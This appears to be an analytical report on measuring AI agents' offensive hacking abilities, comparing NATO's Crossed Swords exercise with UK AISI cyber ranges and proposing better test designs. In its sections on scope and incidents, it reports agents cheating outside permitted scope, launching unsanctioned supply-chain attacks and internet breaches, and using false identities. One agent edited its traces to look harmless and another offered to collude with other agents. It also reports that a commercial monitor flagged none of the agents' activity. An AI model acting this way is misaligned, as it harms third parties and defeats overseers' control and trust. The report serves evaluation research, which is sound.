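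Building an agent usually means choosing a model, writing its instructions, connecting it to tools such as a network scanner, and limiting what it may touch. Deploying it means letting it work on a network, presumably the range in this case. Evaluating it means deciding whether it did what its builders wanted. This goes well beyond the 2025 experiment, because an officer can correct a bad paragraph before anyone acts on the plan, while an agent's bad command may crash a server or reveal the red team before anyone can correct it.

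OpenAI does not say which tasks the agents had, which of its models they used, how participants evaluated them or how well they did. The CCDCOE does not seem to have published these details either. Kovacs describes the agents as part of offensive training in an exercise that combined cyber and kinetic operations. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed the agents with OpenAI's help.

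OpenAI presents Daybreak as a tool for defenders, who use it to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm vulnerabilities and test fixes. Crossed Swords also trains attackers, but the two uses overlap because confirming a vulnerability often involves exploiting it. Commercial models tend to refuse requests to attack a system, so a training stream like this one probably needed special access.

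The other statements in the announcement concern NATO's everyday work. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (2026) quotes Dylan Browne, the head of NATO's technology agency, calling such models "a generational leap in cyber security". His agency is a customer, and he added that it would use what it learned to compare competing products. The article also quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, on helping defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers use them. Neither commented on how the agents performed in the exercise.

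OpenAI also says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. This figure covers NATO's core institutions, and Sky TG24's *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026) notes that it does not directly indicate effectiveness. An agent typically rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one, so it can use millions of tokens without making progress. An agent that takes 100 steps and reads 50,000 tokens at each step uses five million, so 300 billion tokens would cover 60,000 such attempts, whether or not any succeeded.

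The evidence for similar tools is better outside the exercise. OpenAI cites a joint report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, on a review of 27 software projects with models from OpenAI and others. The people who maintain the software, not the models' suppliers, assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. That percentage does not show how many flaws the models missed. Poland's national response team also used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers. Its researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real systems.

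A second supplier, Alias Robotics from the Basque province of Álava, presented its AI platform at Crossed Swords in 2026, according to Alea's *Alias Roboticsen AA erabili dute NATOren azken ziberdefentsa ariketetan* (2026). The company says its systems are meant to improve how defenders identify, analyse and automatically respond to threats, but Alea gives no results. Alea also reports around 250 participants from 40 countries, which supports Teige's figures, although both may have taken them from the organisers' publicity.

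### Why a person and an agent together are hard to score

These trials show that the organisers think AI is useful enough to train with and want people to supervise it. Dall and Hladky expect the important skills to be asking the right questions and analysing the answers critically. A stream for building and evaluating agents is a sensible way to practise both, because participants have to decide what counts as success and then look for failures.

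The trials do not show how far an agent would get alone, and "human oversight" can mean very different arrangements. OpenAI says the training put participants "alongside AI agents as operators", which could mean that the people operated the agents or that the agents worked as operators next to them.

| What the person does | What the agent does | What a successful intrusion would show |
|---|---|---|
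| Approves every command | Suggests the next step | The agent gives useful advice to someone who can judge it |
| Chooses each target and task | Carries out the task | The agent can complete single stages |
| Watches and steps in when something goes wrong | Plans and acts | The agent can do much of the work, depending on how often the person stepped in |
| Sets the goal and reads the result | Everything in between | The agent can manage this intrusion alone |

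Tests of autonomous agents concern the last row. The emphasis on oversight suggests that the exercise used one or more of the other arrangements.

Human help can make an agent look better than it is. If an experienced attacker sees an agent spend an hour on a decoy and redirects it, any later success is partly the attacker's. But people can also hold an agent back. It may have to wait for approval, or its builders may give it poor instructions or too few tools because they have never built an agent before. A mixed team's result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the agent could do.

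Participants who evaluated agents they had built would also have been judging their own work. An outside evaluator would want to know how often a person intervened and how a similar team did on the same targets without an agent. Without this information, even a complete intrusion would be hard to interpret.

### Research towards an automated blue team

The CCDCOE's clearest statement about AI working without people is about defence. In SecurityWeek's *From 60 to 4,000* (2025), Dan Ungureanu, who directed Locked Shields that year, said the centre would continue its internal AI research for the next edition, "bringing us one step closer to a fully automated Blue Team". He did not say how far the research had got or what the automated team would be for.

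AI could serve as an opponent for the Crossed Swords red team, since software that searched for intruders around the clock would give attackers a stronger reason to hide. It could also compete in Locked Shields, where an automated team playing under the same rules as the blue teams would allow a direct comparison between AI and people, at least in defence. No such result is public, and even a high score would need careful interpretation. Ungureanu warned that Locked Shields scores do not directly represent a country's readiness, because teams differ in composition and goals and the exercise is short.

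AI already has other roles in Locked Shields. The 2025 edition introduced what SecurityWeek calls AI-driven narratives. For 2026, the CCDCOE says its academic and industry partners helped it integrate AI "across key components of the exercise", but does not name them. Dynatrace's *Inside Locked Shields 2026* (2026) describes AI experiments in connection with the Partners' Run, a related event that the CCDCOE organised in March. Mauno Pihelgas and Raido Karro took part in the event.

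The boldest claim comes from a supplier, Alias Robotics. Its *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026) says the company demonstrated at Locked Shields 2026 that its language models and its Cybersecurity AI software can run "semi-autonomous defense systems" under heavy attack. The CCDCOE's announcement of that edition does not list Alias Robotics as a partner, but this is weak evidence against the claim. The announcement names fewer than half of the more than 100 industry partners, and the company could have worked with a national team instead. "Semi-autonomous" implies that people still took part in the defence.

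## How are AI agents' end-to-end intrusion abilities measured now?

Testers measure what an AI agent can do alone by giving it a network and a goal, then letting it work without intervening. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a series of results from such tests in 2026.

AISI's earlier tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in one system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, explains that even the hardest of these challenges test skills in isolation, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges but completed a whole simulated intrusion in only three of ten attempts. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a security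 company that tests AI models, describes the same gap, reporting that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

### One attempt on The Last Ones

AISI's main test of whole intrusions in the first half of 2026 was a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a small company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). AISI planted vulnerabilities that form a chain of 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

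A test works roughly like this:

1. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could have broken in from outside.
2. The testers tell the agent its goal and let it choose its own actions.
3. A program called a scaffold connects the model to its tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next command.
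4. The attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of budget, which is 100 million tokens on this range.
5. The testers start again from the beginning, usually ten times for each model, because the same model can take a different route each time.
6. They count how many of the 32 steps the agent completed in each attempt, which is its step score, and how many attempts reached the end.

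In April, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times, the first model to do so.

The two models differed less in ordinary attempts than their averages suggest. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps total 220 steps, of which the three complete attempts account for 96. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement came from the three complete attempts, which would matter most to someone worried about a real attack, but the average alone doesn't show them.

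AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* followed in May with results for a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model that is still changing) of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 |

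The first figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the May post does not explain why it changed. Ten attempts are too few to make differences of this size reliable. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had been equally good, a gap as wide as three completions against six would still have appeared by chance more than a third of the time. The change from no completions by earlier models to several by two new ones is stronger evidence.

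### What a step score depends on

Step scores depend on the token budget, so a score of 22 applies only to the budget used in the test. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download and run.

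GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model about seven months older. AISI points out at least two possible causes of a stall. The agent may lack the technical skill for a particular step, or be unable to keep a long plan going. The score is the same in either case, although one good hint might fix the first problem and would not fix the second.

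The steps also differ in difficulty and follow one assumed route. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart, which marks nine milestones along the 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and so helps readers interpret a step count. But a count along one chain doesn't properly reflect the progress of an agent that finds a different way through. Irregular builds its benchmark around attack trees, diagrams that show the different ways of reaching a goal and what each action requires first. This is closer to how attackers choose between options, though it takes more work to build and the results are harder to summarise in one number.

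### The industrial range

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). No model had completed it by April 2026, and it remained unsolved for longer than The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a range is.

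The agents failed before they reached the industrial part. Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections with ordinary IT systems, and AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 also failed at the IT steps. These results therefore don't show that industrial protocols protect a plant.

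The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts in May. Those three are the best evidence so far that an agent can complete the whole chain, including the industrial part. AISI does not say where the other seven ended, so it is unclear whether the industrial steps stopped any of them. The range also had no defenders, and so no plant operators.

Other results on industrial systems cover only parts of an attack. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) examines how Alias Robotics's Cybersecurity AI software performed in a 48-hour industrial security competition with more than 1,000 teams. According to the paper's title, the software placed in the top ten. The competition used separate challenges to test skills such as analysing malware and reconstructing how a program works, so a high rank does not show that the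 agent could have carried out an intrusion. The researchers also had a commercial interest in the software.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, went further towards real equipment by using Claude to imitate attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant, so that they could adjust the defences and run the same attack again. According to Anthropic, they built a scaffold with ready-made tools that made it easier for the model to act on the network. This is a sensible way to test defences, but people had already done some of the work that an agent on Cooling Tower has to do itself.

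### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer tell the best models apart. It then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

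The company's network has three separately administered parts, for offices, management systems and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections that include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and endpoint protection (software that watches each machine for malicious activity). AISI did not deliberately build in a route to the goal. The agent started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password from the research part.

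OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report from cursdeguvernare.ro, AISI gave the models no hints.

The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The headline figure is for the fastest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The medians are more useful for comparing the two models.

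| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model was therefore nearly three times as fast and cost less than half as much, but completion rates alone would show no difference between the two.

Zero Energy has no planted route and so no predefined steps to count, and its published results are completion rates. This makes the test more realistic, because the agents had to do their own research. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. But completion rates don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to finishing. On The Last Ones, a model could show progress from one version to the next even if it failed every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a finer comparison on separate challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved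 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

A fault in the range's router made the test easier than AISI intended, because the models could reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's conclusion that the models started "from a position of assumed compromise", though still without login details. The successes are therefore evidence about what happens after an attacker has a foothold. AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately.

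Several other conditions favoured the models. A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off because it did not work well on the range, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. The lack of old systems could have helped or hindered the models, since such systems are often the easiest way into a real company.

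AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better scaffolds, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve on it. The claim is reasonable for what the models can do on such a range, but it does not set a minimum for their success against real companies, because the router fault and the missing defenders made the task easier than many real ones. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

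### Did anyone defend, and did alerts matter?

Nobody defended The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts, so they could scan the whole network noisily. Trainees in Crossed Swords could at least watch a screen showing the alerts they set off, and an opponent sometimes acted on those alerts.

Zero Energy had automatic protection software that could block the agents, so they had to work around it. But no security team or AI system investigated what the software reported or responded to incidents. The median attempt lasted more than 15 hours, so a security team that noticed the intrusion in the third hour could have cut off the affected machines before most attempts succeeded.

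*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, is a set of ranges that other researchers can use. Its agents attacked networks of defended machines, and some changed the form of their malicious code to get past the defences. The agents completed what the paper calls a "non-trivial fraction" of the tasks. The defences have some effect on the result, because an agent loses time and tokens when its code is blocked, but they are still software reacting to single events.

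| Range | Who or what defended | What an alert cost the agent | Was staying in scope part of the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Nobody | Nothing | No, the score counts steps and completions |
| Cooling Tower | Nobody | Nothing | No, the score counts steps and completions |
| Zero Energy | Endpoint protection, no security team | Nothing, unless the software blocked the action | No, success meant recovering the password data, and AISI monitored scope separately |
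| *AgentCyberRange* | Defences on the machines | A blocked attempt | The paper's conclusions concern attack ability, not scope |

Real monitoring may miss agents that make no particular effort to hide. AISI tested AI agents against a copy of its own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. It reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. This is among the few published observations of agents facing ordinary detection tools, but it covers one product in one organisation, and security teams usually rely on more than one product.

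The American research organisation RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests should include active defenders. None of the AISI range results above includes a time to detection, so they can't show whether an agent would have finished before someone stopped it.

### Staying within the rules of the test

An agent can also achieve a task's goal by taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action, which AISI calls cheating, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The instructions that set the scope work roughly like a red team's rules of engagement.

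In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it tested cheated in some attempts at its capture-the-flag tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 attempts) for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. These rates can't be applied directly to whole intrusions, because an attack on a range offers far more opportunities to leave the permitted area but may also offer more permitted ways forward.

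On 28 September AISI published a test of more serious behaviour, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim by tampering with software or services the victim relies on. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The comparison may reflect skill as well as a tendency to leave the permitted scope. An older model that left it just as readily might get less far with such an attack, so counting attempted and completed attacks separately would help distinguish the two.

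OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from its own tests. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but it need not contradict AISI's. Ordinary programming work seldom gives an agent a reason to attack anyone, whereas in a difficult intrusion, attacking a forbidden target may be the easiest way to reach the goal. AISI's test is therefore more relevant to how an agent will behave on a range.

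### When agents under test reached real organisations

In 2026 agents under test also acted against real organisations. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face and gained access to its production database. Four versions of Claude also breached outside systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 attempts at one of its cyber challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a volunteer maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately given the AISI agents internet access to download tools, so the agents did not break out of their test environment.

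Part of the cause was how the testers set the task. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several that they could not, but OpenAI notes that the instructions did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. These flaws do not fully explain the behaviour, since AISI also saw it in attempts where the agent had everything it needed.

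The incident also showed that one attempt can affect later ones. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. RAND also saw one model take advantage of a different model's progress on a target. Ten attempts count as ten independent results only if nothing carries over between them, so testers have to reset the range and make sure that agents can't leave anything outside it.

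AISI now wants testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the agents could not look up a recent vulnerability or download a tool, as a human attacker would, and had to build what they lacked. This makes their success more impressive but the test less like a real attack.

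## Could the results of human teams in Crossed Swords serve as a baseline for AI agents?

The results published so far cannot serve as a baseline, although the organisers' unpublished records might. A human baseline measures how people perform on the task an agent faces. Without one, we cannot tell whether an agent that completes 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones is far behind competent attackers or ahead of most of them.

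AISI wants human baselines because it considers them a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. It timed experts on over a third of its single-skill tasks and estimated the rest. It has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more, and its 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate. It therefore has the least timing data for long tasks, which most resemble a whole intrusion.

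### What a usable baseline needs

For the teams' results to serve as a baseline, the people and the agent have to do the same task with the same tools and under the same conditions. Testers must also know how skilled the people are, how long they took and whether anyone helped them, and must have data from enough attempts to separate skill from luck.

Collecting a human baseline takes a lot of work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research non-profit METR had professionals work in the same environment as the agents and recorded their screens and audio to guard against cheating. It paid them bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. METR then removed failed attempts, attempts at tasks outside the study and attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. That left 286 usable results out of about 460.

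*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and how their conditions differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why. Reporting the same details makes sense for hacking tests, but the published accounts of Crossed Swords give them only roughly.

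### How the exercise measures up

The organisers change the scenario every year, so no two red teams have done the same task. Even small changes to a range can greatly affect results. In *On-Range Cyber CogVuln Study*, Gonzalez, Aggarwal and colleagues asked people to break into a small company's database server and delete its financial data. A group of 16 took about 4 hours on average, while another group of 11 took about 15 hours on a version with added traps that exploited common errors of judgement. Part of the difference may be due to the small groups, or to breaks if the clock kept running. Still, the difference is a good reason not to compare a red team from 2016 with one from 2018, or either with an agent.

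An AI agent could not do the whole Crossed Swords task because some of it is physical, such as carrying a server out of a building. Testers would have to remove or simulate those parts, so the human teams' results would come from a different operation than the agent's.

The trainees' skill is also uncertain. Most have not trained together, so a team's result reflects how new the team is as well as its members' ability. Individual professionals also differ widely. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten paid professionals to spend at least 10 hours each looking for weaknesses in a university's live network. The professionals' scores, which combined the difficulty and severity of what each person found, ranged from 25.4 to 111.4.

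The researchers' best agent scored 95.2 and beat nine of the ten professionals. The one who scored higher had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the standard machine, so the conditions were not quite equal. If the baseline had been one of the weaker professionals, the agent would have looked several times better than a human expert.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) found a similar problem in a hacking contest. Its estimate of how long a task AI could handle changed with the share of top human teams it counted as experts.

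No one has published how long a Crossed Swords red team took to compromise a target. In 2019, Blumbergs and colleagues planned to study what participants learn and remember, and the best practices for red teams.

The exercise also fails the requirement of no outside help, because the organisers give hints. Since 2025 some participants have also used AI, so a recent team's results might not be a purely human baseline.

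### 1,200 person-hours against 20

About fifty trainees worked on the 24-hour operation of 2019, so the red team spent at most 50 × 24 = 1,200 person-hours. This is 60 times AISI's estimate for The Last Ones. The true figure was lower, because sub-teams wait for each other's results, and some trainees command or guard the operation instead of attacking.

The 20 hours are an estimate of what one expert needs to finish The Last Ones, while the 1,200 are the maximum available to the Crossed Swords team for a task the organisers had made too large to finish. The ratio therefore doesn't show that Crossed Swords is 60 times as hard. Its range was about ten times the size of The Last Ones, and the team's work included forensics and entering buildings. The 1,200 hours also leave out the time that liaisons and instructors spent helping.

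Hours are a poor measure of effort. Lin and colleagues found that the time people spent actively working did not correlate with their success. Arik and colleagues describe two Locked Shields teams, each with just over 100 people from 25 organisations. One finished in the top ten and the other in the last third.

Multiplying or dividing a team's time also doesn't give one person's time, because a team can work on several problems at once. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, based many of his estimates on the fastest solving times in hacking contests. He later agreed with a reader that these times reflect the fastest group and that a typical expert would take longer. Using them makes the tasks that AI can solve look shorter than they are, which Peters thought might help explain why his results were much lower than METR's.

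### One success in five or six attempts

One full success in the five or six editions before 2019 is a rate of 20% or 17%. With so few attempts, the true rate is very uncertain, which makes it a weak baseline for AI agents.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty. If a team succeeded in a share p of n attempts, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

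For one success in five, p is 0.2 and n is 5. This gives (0.584 ± 0.520) / 1.768, or about 4% to 62%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed Swords, 1 of 5 editions | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| Crossed Swords, 1 of 6 editions | 17% | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April 2026, 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Newer checkpoint on The Last Ones, May 2026, 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

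Even if the red teams and the agents had attacked the same network, a tester could not tell from these numbers which was better. A tester would need about 23 attempts on each side to distinguish a true success rate of 20% from one of 60%, using the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At one edition a year, Crossed Swords would take more than two decades to provide the human attempts.

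The calculation still overstates how much the exercise can tell us, because it assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success. AISI's ten attempts come close to meeting this assumption, since the same model starts again on the same range. The editions of Crossed Swords differed in network, team, objectives and help. If the chances of success in five editions were 70%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, we would expect one success on average, but the resulting rate of 20% would match the chance in none of the five editions and would not predict the result of the sixth.

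### Human baselines from 2025 and 2026

Better human data exists. The most useful for whole intrusions comes from *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), which studied how errors of judgement affect human attackers and did not involve AI agents. The project ran three experiments between July 2024 and March 2025, with 19 skilled attackers in the first and 20 in each of the others. Each participant spent two eight-hour days attacking a separate, identical copy of a simulated company network with about 40 machines.

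That makes 59 attempts in at most 944 person-hours. One Crossed Swords operation can use more hours than this and yields a single attempt.

The range also distinguished stronger attackers from weaker ones, as a baseline must. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR3* (2025), the US intelligence agencies' research body's summary of the third experiment, reports that more skilled people made more progress. But the objectives were open-ended and changed every four hours, so there is no completion rate to compare with an agent's. The second experiment suits a baseline best, because the other two included planted traps.

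*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with far more participants. RAND, which ran it for AISI, gave 157 people three complete attack chains and let half of them use AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which solved each in under an hour, with a person stepping in only when a process hung. The human participants had eight hours. This is a direct comparison on the same tasks, but the people were novices and technical users, so it shows little about how agents compare with professional attackers. There are also hardly any human times to compare on the harder chains, because almost nobody finished them.

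| | Same task for everyone | Skill | Times | Attempts | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed Swords to 2018 | No, it changed every year | Specialists, with no published measure | Not published | 5 or 6 | Hints, not counted |
| Beltz and colleagues | Yes, within each experiment | Questionnaires and skills tests | Keystrokes and commands | 59 | None described |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Yes, within each group | Questionnaires | Averages for each group | 11 to 16 per group | Hints and full answers on request |
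| Aguirre and colleagues | Yes | Novices and technical users | Recorded | 157 people | AI for half of them |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes, but on a live network | Self-reported qualifications | Recorded for each finding | 10 | None described |

Experts are scarce and expensive, so studies that use them tend to be small. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research with ten security professionals, who did separate tasks instead of a whole intrusion. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which tests defenders, used five people for its human comparison, three against one kind of simulated attacker and two against another.

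### The case for using the exercise anyway

Crossed Swords brings together about fifty specialists a year, many from national cyber units, for an operation that starts with gaining access to the target's systems. Few research budgets could pay for this, and the exercise already has monitoring in place. Much of the equipment is unfamiliar to the participants, so the exercise also tests how quickly skilled people learn a new system, which matters for comparison with an agent working on a protocol it has rarely seen.

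The hints are less of a problem if the agent succeeds. If an agent with the same network and deadline received no help and achieved every objective that didn't require physical force, it would have matched the best result of several expert teams that did have help. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because the team had advantages the agent lacked. This argument only partly holds, because the red team also had disadvantages. Its members had only just met, and the organisers had made sure they would run out of time.

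The older records may be the most valuable because they come from before the organisers brought AI into the exercise, although some trainees may have used chatbots by 2023 or 2024. As attackers come to rely on AI, it will be harder to find skilled people who work without it, and nobody can now time the earlier teams.

### What the organisers would have to record and release

A usable baseline from a future edition would need at least:

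- a saved copy of the network, so that an agent can attack the same machines;
- each sub-team's start, control and first-alert times for every target;
- every hint, with its time and content, and any use of AI;
- the trainees' relevant experience, listed under numbers instead of names;
- the mission objectives the team achieved, and the reason it missed the others.

The data release by Beltz and colleagues shows that this is technically possible. It identifies people by number and synchronizes their keystrokes, commands, notes, network traffic and alerts to one clock. The data from the third experiment alone takes up 2.8 terabytes.

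The organisers of NATO's exercise would find it harder to be so open. Maennel could not always get participants to tell her things such as how they handle incidents, and the organisers limited the number of survey questions she could ask. National cyber commands are unlikely to publish their people's keystrokes, which would show how they work. Times, hint counts and results reveal much less. The organisers could also lend the saved network to a testing body such as AISI without publishing it, which would keep the solutions out of the text that developers use to train new models.

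## What could tests of AI agents borrow from the exercise, and at what cost?

Testers can borrow the design of Crossed Swords more easily than its results, because they can copy a feature without knowing how any past red team did on it. They could use six features to measure things about an agent that a step score leaves out. Some cost almost nothing once the range exists, but others need people or equipment for every attempt.

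### Objectives defined by effect

The red team's orders specify a result, such as cutting the power to an enemy base, and let the team choose the route. In The Last Ones, the agent also has a set goal, which is to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). But the step score only measures progress along a single chain of steps, so an agent gets no credit for trying other sensible ways in.

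On a range with several routes, testers could see whether an agent chooses its targets well and whether it recovers when a route closes. Agents seem to choose targets badly. *AgentCyberRange*, where 113 of the 156 internal machines are decoys off the attack route, reports that agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness. In one failed case, the agents took over a company's internal wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords that would have led them further. Crossed Swords assigns a whole sub-team to find such information.

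To make this repeatable, the builders would define each objective as a network state that a program can check. *AgentCyberRange* does this with marker files on each machine, and its harder tasks require a marker in a folder that only an administrator can use. The builders would give each objective at least two routes, have a person complete both, and close one route in half of the agent's attempts without telling it. The difference in completion rates between the two halves would show how well the agent changes its plan.

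Partial progress becomes hard to compare when agents take different routes, because they pass different points. Completion rates alone would hide near misses, as on Zero Energy. Testers can mostly solve this by counting only the milestones that every route has to pass, such as the first machine under the agent's control or entry to the protected part of the network. They lose some detail but no longer penalise an agent for taking an unexpected route. Somebody still has to review unplanned routes, since some are clever and others exploit a fault in the range. *AgentCyberRange* acknowledges that its automatic checks may miss valid alternatives.

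*AgentCyberRange* also has a repeatable substitute for the hints that Crossed Swords trainees receive. It offers three fixed levels of help, so testers know exactly how much each agent had. In tasks inside a company network, an agent at the lowest level knows only the address of its entry point, and at the highest it also has a map and a list of specific weaknesses. GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of these tasks at the lowest level and 46.3% at the highest.

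### Users who judge a lure

The agent starts with a connection to the network on The Last Ones and Zero Energy, so neither range tests whether it could get in by deceiving an employee. *AgentCyberRange* also leaves out phishing and other social engineering. The ability to deceive people is worth testing because agents have already tried to use it. In the July incident at AISI, the agent used false identities to push malicious code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, describes outside tests in which GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities, this time against simulated maintainers.

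The Crossed Swords blue team shows how to test lures safely, by having role-players decide whether each one is good enough to open. Irregular's benchmark for AI agents does something similar with simulated employees, whose security awareness varies with their role and whose responses are modelled on research into human behaviour. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't check how realistic these employees are.

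### The problem of human judges

Human judges would make the results of different attempts hard to compare, because an agent's success rate would depend partly on the judge. Suppose an agent completes the intrusion in half of the attempts in which its lure works. It would succeed in 40% of attempts with a lenient judge who opens 80% of its lures, but in only 20% with a strict judge who opens 40%.

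Using the same judge for every attempt solves only part of the problem. People get tired, become more suspicious after the first few lures, and may recognise an agent's style. A judge who knows which company's model wrote a message may also be influenced by their opinion of that company.

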